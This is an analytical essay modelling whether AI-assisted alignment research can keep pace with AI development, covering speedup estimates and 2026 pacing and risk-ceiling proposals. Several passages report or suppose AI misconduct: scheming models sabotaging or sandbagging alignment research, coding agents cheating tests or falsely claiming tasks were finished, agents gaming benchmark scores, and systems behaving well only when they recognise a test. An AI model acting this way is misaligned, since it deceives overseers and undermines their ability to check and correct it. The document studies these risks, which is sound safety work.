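So far, AI has only made researchers faster. It might also be able to solve problems that people could never solve alone, which would make it pointless to ask whether people will finish before AGI arrives.

Carlsmith argues that how hard alignment would be for people working alone is the wrong question. Like Leike, he would first aim to build a trustworthy AI that can do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, which he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). Building this is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could do the same research. So if people can solve the whole problem by themselves, they can also build an alignment MVP. But they might be able to build one even if they can't solve the whole problem by themselves, and it might then help them solve the rest.

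We should then ask whether alignment will be solved before AI can take control, rather than before AGI arrives. If solving alignment requires AGI-level help, the chance of solving it before AGI is zero. But people could still find a solution after AGI arrives and before AI can take control. If that gap contains 20 human-speed years of development work, with equal multipliers and a hazard of 3 percent, the chance of finding a solution in time is 45 percent. If it contains only two years of work, the chance is 6 percent.

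Someone who is unsure whether alignment needs AGI's help can average the two possibilities. With even odds and a 20-year gap, alignment has a 21 percent chance of coming before AGI and a 57 percent chance of coming before AI able to take control. Both figures reflect the same expectations about research, but they would give very different impressions if reported separately.

The argument depends on a useful gap between having AI that can do alignment research and losing control of AI. Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of causing a loss of control could also do alignment research at the level of the best human experts, partly because a rogue AI would eventually need to align its own successors. So somebody would probably have AI capable of the research for at least some time before losing control. He doesn't claim that this period would be long, and he thinks that even a successful alignment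 MVP might not have enough time.

People could also shorten the gap by handing over power voluntarily. A forecaster at AI Futures Project, replying to a reader, was less worried about AI escaping than about people giving too much power to misaligned AI and realising too late. An AI given power this way would not need to be able to defeat people trying to stop it.

The argument also fails if no number of human-level researchers could solve the problem, because a higher multiplier would then not help. Carlsmith's remaining options in that case are to avoid building superintelligence or to look for ways to enhance human researchers, for example by emulating human brains on computers.

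### Can people use research from AI they don't trust?

One objection is that the plan is circular. People want AI to work out how to make AI trustworthy, but until that work is finished they have no good reason to trust the AI doing it. An AI with goals of its own could sabotage the research or deliberately do worse work than it is capable of. It could also propose a method that would make its successors loyal to it.

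Carlsmith offers three replies:

- **The first capable researchers may not be scheming.** In 2025, he thought it quite unlikely that current models were secretly working towards goals of their own. If AI can do top-level research soon, it may be built in much the same way. It could also work on short, limited tasks without having any long-term goal.
- **People may be able to detect or prevent scheming.** They can examine a model's internal workings, study how its behaviour changes between situations, and deliberately create scheming models to practise on. Weaker AI can help with this before anyone has a full alignment researcher.
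- **People may be able to get useful work from an AI that is scheming.** They would have to check its research well enough to catch sabotage, get it to work at its full ability, and prevent it from escaping or manipulating them. Carlsmith finds this prospect frightening, and thinks the first response should be to look for another plan. If people do try it, they should use the research to replace the untrusted AI as soon as possible.

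Some people reject the first reply because they think any AI capable of serious science would reflect on what it really wants and turn against its developers. Carlsmith notes that this is a strong prediction about how much science harmless AI can do. But the reply could still be wrong, since Anthropic's experiment with careless training suggests that ordinary training could produce a research assistant willing to sabotage its work.

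The third reply works best for experiments and mathematical proofs, where people can check a result without trusting whoever produced it. It works least well for conceptual work, which is also the hardest to speed up.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could go badly wrong even if the AI isn't scheming. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next is safe. Suppose one generation writes ten papers, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous successor. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten papers are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, it could be as high as 1 in 10. (The probabilities are invented, but the example of ten papers with a shared assumption is theirs.) Copies of one model have the same training and blind spots, so many papers that agree may be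 little better evidence than one.

They also give examples of unreliable work by models from the first half of 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 percent of attempts. Many such faults are still fairly easy to catch. The worry is that when later work is harder to check, people might discover a mistake only after releasing a misaligned AI.

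Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make AI reliable at these judgements. One is to train it on similar tasks that people can check, and hope that what it learns carries over. The other is to break a difficult judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AI systems debate until a person has to settle only one point. Both have unsolved problems, because people can't confirm that an ability has carried over to a task they can't evaluate, and existing debate methods don't handle evidence with linked errors well.

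We can include this doubt in the two-stage model by counting only the solutions that work. In the case with equal multipliers, about 9 of the 42 percentage points come from people's research in the first stage and 33 from research with AI. If only half of the solutions found with AI work, and people act on the first one that looks right, the chance of a working solution before AGI falls to 25 percent. That is slightly worse than if alignment research went half as fast as development but every solution worked.

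This also lets us estimate the effect of skipping checks. Suppose careful checking would catch every false solution, and skipping it would double alignment's speed relative to development. The chance of having something that looks like a solution would rise from 42 to 63 percent, but the chance of having a real one would fall unless at least 61 percent of the unchecked solutions worked.

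## Evidence on whether AI speeds up alignment as much as AI development

The two-stage calculation depends mainly on m_S/m_C, the ratio of AI's speedup of alignment research to its speedup of AI development. By late 2026, researchers had measured parts of both speedups, but they knew much more about the speedup of AI development.

### From finished tasks to faster development

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents working alone finished 46 percent of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports a success rate of 79 percent for checking on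 training runs but only 25 percent for complex code that runs finished models.

These success rates don't measure how much AI speeds up research. They cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, and that mix changed between March and October, so the change in the rates may partly reflect researchers learning what to delegate. To estimate the speedup, we also need to know how much of a researcher's time such tasks used to take and how long the results take to check.

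Suppose these tasks make up half of a researcher's job, agents succeed on 46 percent of them, and the researcher does everything else by hand. If checking each result takes a fifth as long as doing the task, the researcher works only 1.15 times as fast. If the tasks were the whole job and checking took no time, the speedup would be 1.85 times. If the tasks were half the job and agents never failed, it would be only 1.67 times, because the researcher would still have to do the other half by hand and check the agents' results. These estimates leave out work that nobody would have had time for without agents, so the true speedup could be higher.

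Coding has probably sped up more than research as a whole. In AI Futures Project's mid-2026 forecast, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI had doubled coding speed at AGI companies. He expected the gain over human speed to double every five months, which would bring coding to twenty times human speed after about 21 months.

Kwa (2026) estimates the effect of faster coding on research at Anthropic, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, then by a standard economic formula a researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. But AI progress also depends on computing power. Kwa borrows a rough estimate that progress grows as the 0.55 power of labour, so AI development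 would go 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast.

The 2.8 estimate barely changes if coding and other research tasks can partly substitute for each other, or if each is useless without some of the other. It depends more on the value of the extra code. AI tends to write longer programs, and people now ask for software they would not have bothered to write by hand, so Kwa lowers his central estimate to about 2.5.

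The effect of labour speedups on progress is more doubtful. Under the formula Kwa uses, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses about five times, and reads AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight. Anthropic has said that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the gain it observes. Redwood Research takes this to mean about 40 times, and thinks a gain that large would much more than double the pace of progress.

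METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) avoids much of this by looking at results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, as METR guesses, the increase of 0.9 implies a multiplier of about 1.7, or 1.4 to 2.4 across the confidence interval.

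*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, so 1.8 seems a reasonable value for m_C at one leading company in late 2026. That value could easily be wrong, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and because benchmarks cover only well-specified tasks.

### Alignment research with a score to improve

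The best evidence that AI can speed up alignment research comes from problems where a computer can score each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks. They assigned five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on each failure in a small open model.

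The agents read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent the model to a separate evaluator. They repeated this for up to 48 hours, seeing the score after each attempt. They shared their results, but they never saw the test questions and didn't know about one further benchmark that Chen and colleagues held back. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

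Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best AI methods reduced all ten failures and also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmarks. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, AI closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

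The comparison was unfair to the people. They each submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The winning AI method was also the best of about 150, so luck probably raised its score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest.

A research multiplier is also hard to estimate from these results. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass the best human idea, not much less time than the people had. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, so a lab could run many of them. How much that would speed up research depends on how many ideas are worth trying and how much computing power is left to test them.

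Chen and colleagues found that agents given a human researcher's idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction. If this holds more widely, a shortage of experienced researchers may not limit this kind of work.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had raised that version's score on a simulated safety audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is encouraging for plans in which each model helps to align the next. But Sonnet's task was to raise this same audit score, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

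Agents have done well on a harder problem too. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked them how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which resembles people supervising AI smarter than they are. The agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that, on one set of chat data, the agents closed 97 percent of the gap to a model trained on correct answers, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

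A higher score doesn't always mean better alignment. Some agents in the study of ten failures resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the reported methods came from those 39. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of three case studies from Arcadia Impact, found that agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly and often misunderstood the purpose of the task. It also reports that people who read the agents' long, technical logs often got the wrong impression of what had happened.

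### Alignment research without a score

Research also requires deciding which projects are worth doing, and no benchmark can settle that in half an hour. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could at least predict what experienced safety researchers would decide. The researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which people strongly preferred one.

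An experienced researcher would agree with these choices an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent agreement.

With only 92 pairs, a score of 60 percent has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the best model was clearly worse than people and may have been little better than chance.

A reader of *TASTE* objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model could not search the web or think for long. Both might have judged better with more time. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will work, so a model with better judgement than the experts could get a low score.

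Models also have trouble choosing what to research in other fields. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four research areas with the papers that researchers in those areas later published. The models often picked similar topics but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. In blind ratings, experts placed the AI proposals furthest behind the human papers on chance of success. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so the models probably weren't finding good ideas that people had missed.

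Poor judgement by AI systems should slow AI development as well, and OpenAI's researchers complain about it. But The Rundown AI also reports that they credited the company's coding agent with helping to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, on tasks whose results people could verify. Developers can make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and keeping those that raise a model's scores. Alignment researchers can use the same method to reduce deception on a benchmark, but not to find out whether the benchmark predicts what a much more capable model will do.

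Chen and colleagues expect this difference to grow. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each test took only half an hour. Some future failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, and others will have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet. The researchers worry that alignment could keep improving but fall behind capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

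Carlsmith argues that AI can do a huge amount of experimental work on evaluation itself, which is a reason for more hope. For example, it could test whether a method for supervising AI catches errors that researchers have planted. If this works, a score would replace human judgement in some research. So far the evidence shows only that AI is good at improving a measure once people have chosen it.

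### What mathematics adds

In November 2026, people using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a proof made with Claude in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

A prior based on elapsed time would have given a solution a low probability. At the end of 2024 the problem was 165 years old, so the time-invariant Laplace rule gave it a 2/167, or 1.2 percent, chance of being solved within two years. The solution is only weak evidence against the rule, because we are picking out a success after the fact. If a hundred famous problems each had a 1.2 percent chance, there would be a 70 percent chance of at least one being solved. A proper test of the rule requires listing the problems in advance.

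In 2022, the forecaster Nuño Sempere listed 206 open conjectures and used Laplace's rule, with each year as a trial, to predict how many would be resolved. His 90 percent ranges were 6 to 16 within three years, 11 to 24 within five and 23 to 40 within ten. His post gives only these predictions, which he planned to check in 2025, 2027 and 2032.

The three-year count could help choose between the priors discussed earlier. At the rate of 1 percent a year that Hisano and Sornette could not reject, about six of the 206 problems would be resolved in three years, which is at the very bottom of Sempere's range. At Davidson's rate of 1 in 170 a year, fewer than four would be. The five-year count will be more useful for judging the effect of AI, because it will include the successes of 2026. If it is well above 24, the yearly chance of mathematicians resolving a problem has probably risen in a way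 that Laplace's rule can't predict.

One reader pointed out that the 206 conjectures are not independent tests, since whatever makes one easier to resolve may help with many others. AI is one such shared cause. A high count of resolved conjectures would therefore be good evidence that the hazard rose in mathematics, but much weaker evidence that Laplace's rule fails for research in general.

The likely mistake in the 1.2 percent is to treat a year of research with AI as equal to a year without it. Suppose AI made mathematics go ten times as fast, so that two calendar years contained twenty years of work at the old speed. The same rule would then give 20/185, or 11 percent. We can do the same for alignment over the next three years:

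| Alignment prior, counting from 2001 | Chance of a solution in three years, at human speed | At ten times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 11% | 55% |
| First-trial probability of 1/300 | 0.9% | 8% |

Decades of failure by people working without AI are a weak reason to expect AI to fail, provided AI speeds up the work. The Riemann proof makes this easier to believe for problems whose solutions are easy to check, but it is much less informative about alignment.

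An AI can make thousands of wrong attempts at a proof in Lean and waste only computing power, because the proof checker will reject them all. People only need to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant. Without such a check, mistakes can get through even in mathematics. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a set of mathematical results on 6 October 2026, withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. But a careful reader could find the sign error, because it was in the written argument.

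Nobody can check in a comparable way whether a system is aligned. People haven't been able to write down exactly what an AI should do in every situation, so there is no theorem to give to the checker. Even if an AI could prove any theorem, people would still have to decide which one would show that a system is safe. An aligned system must also behave well in situations it hasn't faced, and a system might behave well in a test only because it recognises the test.

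### Which ratios remain possible

No study has measured m_S for alignment research as a whole. As a rough illustration, suppose that AI makes alignment work with a clear score ten times faster and leaves the rest at human speed. If w is the share of the work that has a clear score, measured by the time people would need for it, then

m_S = 1/(w/10 + 1 − w)

The next table divides this by 1.8, the estimate for development. The last column shows the chance that alignment is solved before AGI if the ratio stays the same after AI automates research. It uses the same inputs as the earlier two-stage example: a hazard of 3 percent a year, three years until automated research, and 15 human-speed years of development work after that.

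| Share of alignment work with a clear score | m_S | m_S/m_C | Alignment first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.6 | 29% |
| 20 percent | 1.2 | 0.7 | 33% |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 1.0 | 42% |
| 80 percent | 3.6 | 2.0 | 63% |

The factor of ten is invented, but the multiplier depends more on the share of work that is scored. If AI did that work instantly, the second row's multiplier would rise only from 1.2 to 1.25.

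For 2026, a ratio anywhere from about 0.6 to 2 seems possible. Unless m_C is higher than 1.8, a ratio below 0.6 would mean that AI was slowing alignment research. That could happen if researchers spent more time sorting through plausible but useless results than AI saved them, but there is no good evidence that it has. A ratio of 2 would require most of the remaining work to resemble the experiments on ten measurable failures. The best guess is probably a little below 1, because the hardest part of aligning superhuman systems is also the hardest to score.

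The ratio also depends on how much computing power companies give to safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

These limits will not hold for long if AI keeps improving. The ratio can't be very low today because AI hasn't yet sped up development much. If development goes 25 times as fast and the essential alignment work still goes at human speed, the ratio falls to 0.04, and in this example the chance that alignment comes first falls to 10 percent. If AI learns to do that work too, and people can tell when it has done it well, the ratio could stay near 1 or rise above it. We can't tell from current evidence which will happen, because it comes from a period when people still did most of the work that has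 no score.

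## When alignment is partial, or AGI is delayed until it is ready

The calculations so far treat alignment as either solved or unsolved when AGI arrives, so removing 90 percent of the danger by then counts as the same failure as removing none. They also treat AGI's arrival date as fixed by outside forces, although the companies building AGI could choose to wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* allows for partial progress and delay by replacing the race between alignment and AGI with a growing stock of safety knowledge that lowers a continuing risk.

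### A stock of safety knowledge

The model covers the period from the Automated Coder to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, is 0 at the start of this period and 1 at the end, and AGI would come somewhere on the way, probably near the end. A company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability grows at the rate

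dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

where K is the company's computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. In the paper's example ε is 0.5, so four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. The term φ(F) reflects AI's help with its own development and rises tenfold over the period.

Safety knowledge, S, starts at zero and grows at the rate

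dS/dt = σ · y(s)

Here σ is the knowledge gained in a month of normal effort, and y(s) is the speed of learning, relative to normal, when safety gets a share s of the computing power. It equals 1 at the normal share of 5 percent and rises to only 2.74 at 100 percent, because returns diminish and half of normal learning needs no computing power of its own.

The hazard of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, is then

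[h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model of a given capability. This danger builds up with every month of use because the model could turn against its developers on any day. The second term is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how much capability increases, not how long the increase takes. Safety knowledge, S, multiplies both terms by e^(−S), so each additional 0.69 units halves the hazard, but no amount brings it to zero.

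Suppose a company develops AI at half the speed and learns nothing about safety. The first danger doubles because the company spends twice as long with each AI model. The second danger doesn't change, since the company still takes the same steps, so the delay makes things worse overall. In the model, delay usually helps only because it gives S time to grow.

### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from AI Futures Project in August 2026. The group supposed that the period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. That chance might fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors judged each company's risk and the government capped it. The group said it was highly uncertain and gave these numbers "for the sake of example".

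*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds the value of σ at which the risk cap lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. It treats the cap as a one-year pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its normal rate. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe is a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.39. If knowledge grows by 0.086 a month, a year's growth multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36, which leaves 0.49. The existing model adds about 0.02 during the pause, for a total of 0.51, which is a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

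So σ was set to 0.086 to reproduce a guess about how well a regulation would work, without drawing on any experiment on alignment. The 75 percent is also at the high end. The paper mentions a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

### Limiting both the risk and the delay

A government might want to promise that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of AI development will come more than a year late. The group estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. The paper sets the ceiling at 0.049 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies.

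Without any safety knowledge, just having the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Lowering the hazard to the ceiling takes ln 57, or about 4.05, units of knowledge. A company that put all its computing power into safety would gain 0.086 × 2.74, or 0.236, units a month, so it would need 17.2 months. It has 30 months, the normal 18 plus a year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as assumed, no plan can keep both promises.

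Even a productivity of 0.57 is too low in practice, because it leaves no computing power for developing AI. The paper finds a policy that works at 0.69, with an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. The company works only on safety for the first year. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. Customers would get no service for 30 months and would lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. Nobody knows whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

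The ceiling alone allows a much higher risk than the policy produces. If the hazard stayed at 0.049 a month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent.

### When delay adds risk

Whether to wait another month depends on what the month would teach and what it would cost. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead, m the knowledge gained in a month of waiting, and w the monthly hazard of the model that already exists. If the company later resumes the same path, a short wait lowers cumulative hazard by about

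m · A − w

for each month. At the start this is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or 0.117. Because the first model is barely dangerous, an early pause would still be worthwhile if research were only a fiftieth as productive as assumed. By month 15.9 of 18 the value is negative. By then the current model is so dangerous that running it for another month adds more hazard than a month of learning would remove from the rest of the path.

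This case against late pauses assumes that the danger ends after month 18. If it continued, knowledge gained late would protect people for much longer, and a late pause could be worthwhile. AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the risk of going too fast is higher and smarter AI could help with alignment. To test this, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* supposes that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of early knowledge goes out of date. The best time for a one-year pause then moves from the start to month 9.2, but the risk is only slightly lower, at 27 percent compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

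If safety research achieves nothing, a steady slowdown adds risk. Limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. Requiring companies to do their research with old models would raise it by about 17 points, because this slows development most near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

An early pause can reduce risk even if nobody learns anything from it, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. In the example, this lowers the risk by about 5 points. The result assumes that taking the same steps faster is no more dangerous, which seems doubtful. AI Futures Project worries that computing power left over from an international pause could cause a very fast and risky takeoff once the agreement ended.

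### What a year of delay can buy

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same model to study competing companies. One of its results lets us compare several ways of finishing a year late. All the figures assume σ is 0.086.

| What companies do | Delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Develop at full speed | None | 75% |
| Develop more slowly throughout, with the normal safety effort | 1 year | 47% |
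| Pause at the start, with the normal safety effort | 1 year | 40% |
| Pause at the start, and move research computing power to safety during the pause | 1 year | 15% |
| Spend the first year entirely on safety, then give safety all spare computing power | 1 year | 2% |

The 40 percent is an input, and the other percentages are results. In this model, how companies use the year matters more than whether they take it, since the last four rows have the same delay but range from 47 to 2 percent.

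If the question is treated as a yes-or-no race with McAleese's threshold of 1 in 1,000, alignment counts as unsolved in every row, even though the chance of catastrophe is nearly forty times higher in the first row than in the last.

The model also implies that no pause at this stage could meet the threshold. With all computing power on safety, the hazard from the existing AI starts at 0.00235 a month and is multiplied by e^(−0.236) each month. Over a long pause, it adds up to 0.00235/0.236, or about 1 percent. To meet the threshold, researchers would have to learn more before the Automated Coder exists, or developers would have to stop running it while researchers learned.

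### Making AGI wait for alignment

If developers wait for a solution, AGI is delayed because alignment is unfinished, whereas in the earlier examples an outside cause moved both dates. Waiting makes the two dates positively correlated and raises the chance that alignment comes first. The earlier correlations could lower that chance when alignment was behind, but this one can't, because AGI's date can only move later, and only when alignment needs the time.

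Suppose again that alignment has a hazard of 3 percent a year and AGI 10 percent. Developers agree that if AGI comes within reach first, they will hold it back for up to L years. Alignment then fails to come first only if it is behind when AGI is ready and is still unsolved L years later, so

P = 1 − h_A/(h_S + h_A) · e^(−h_S·L)

Delaying AGI by up to one year raises P only from 23 to 25 percent, and delaying it by up to five years raises P to 34 percent. But AI that can do nearly everything people can might greatly speed up alignment research. If the hazard rate for solving alignment is ten times higher during the delay, P is 43 percent with a one-year limit and 83 percent with a five-year limit.

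With no time limit, alignment would always come first for as long as the agreement held, so what matters during the wait is whether alignment is solved before the agreement collapses. If the agreement has a 50 percent yearly hazard of collapsing, it lasts two years on average, and the chance of solving alignment during the wait is 3/53, or about 6 percent, which gives an overall P of 27 percent. If alignment research is ten times as fast during the wait, that chance rises to 30/80, or about 38 percent, and the overall P to 52 percent.

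In the stock model, only some rules make AGI's date respond to alignment in this way. A fixed pause or a fixed limit on research computing power delays AI by the same amount whether safety research goes well or badly, and the risk varies instead. A ceiling on risk causes a longer delay when alignment turns out to be harder. The ceiling that delays AI by 12 months at the assumed productivity would delay it by 25 months if safety research were half as productive, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

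### The pacing proposals of 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to slow AI development deliberately, or "pace the frontier". AI Futures Project responded with four options:

- **A pause.** Companies stop improving their most capable models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers.
- **Minimum shares.** Companies give at least 70 percent of their computing power to customers and 25 percent to safety research, and publish the results of that research.
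- **Older models for research.** Companies may use AI in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A cap on risk.** Outside assessors estimate the existential risk from each company, which must stay below a level such as 1 percent a month.

The cap would make AGI's date depend on alignment. The group considers it the best option if governments run it well, but the risk estimates would be subjective, companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use the rules to punish a company it disliked. The group also admits that 1 percent a month is an enormous risk. By comparison, US aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

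In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, he thinks this could give alignment and related research another year or two. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the chance of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, and so isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. The stock model fits this view better than a race with fixed hazards does.

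Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, comes closest to proposing that AGI be delayed. *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Under the central proposal, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to reach a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. The proposal would delay AGI only until developers reached the milestone, which would be useful progress but well short of solving alignment.

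The limits would also be hard to set. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece and makes a simple comparison misleading. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's own figures and an offer to work on shared measures. But he notes that perplexity covers only the first stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could presumably make a model much more capable without crossing the limit.

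Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, conclude that limiting perplexity would be good, but less good than other ways of pacing. They worry, among other things, that companies could game the measure. Limits on computing power have a similar weakness, because much research serves both safety and capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research escape the limit. The stock model leaves out this problem because it treats safety and capability research as separate.

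In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Why competing companies might not wait

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. In Gan's model, when three companies compete, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a rule set the same research share for all three, chosen to maximise their combined expected payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent.

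A company that speeds up bears only a third of the risk it adds to the industry and improves its own chance of winning the market, so it will accept another month of delay only if that month lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, because the rule counts the whole risk and no company gains on the others.

The 18 months should not count as a prediction, because Gan chose the value of a head start so that competing companies would finish in that time. Only the 69 months is a result. The 69 months also reflects only the companies' own interests, so it isn't necessarily the best pace for everyone else. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, so coordination still helps a lot, but there is less risk to remove.

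Restraint by one company alone would reduce the risk much less. If one of the three nearly stopped its capability research, its rivals would cut the share of their computing power they spend on it only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall to 57 percent. Gan finds that companies would slow down voluntarily if all of them published every capability finding immediately, since none could then get ahead. The model leaves out the possibility that foreign rivals would use the findings too.

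In a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which Gan discusses, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed raise a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while resources put into safety lower the risk of disaster but slow the company down. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

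Both models suggest that companies need a binding agreement on speed, which they don't yet have. Gan also looks at the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the US president signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of five AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

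Its audits could still reduce risk by getting companies to do more safety work. To estimate the upper limit of this benefit, Gan supposes that every company raises the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent. The companies respond by racing harder, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

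### The number nobody has measured

The race model requires the probability that researchers will solve alignment by each date. The stock model accounts for partial progress and shows what a delay could achieve, but it requires the rate at which research removes danger. Nobody has measured either quantity, and the stock model's results depend heavily on that rate.

The next table changes only σ. It keeps the one-year pause at the start, normal safety effort and a 75 percent risk at full speed.

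| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe after a one-year pause |
|---|---|
| Twice as high as assumed | 17% |
| As assumed | 40% |
| Half as high | 57% |
| Zero | 76% |

Someone who thinks the first and last rows are equally likely should expect a 46 percent risk. This is higher than the 40 percent risk at the average productivity because doubling productivity lowers the risk by less than losing all productivity raises it.

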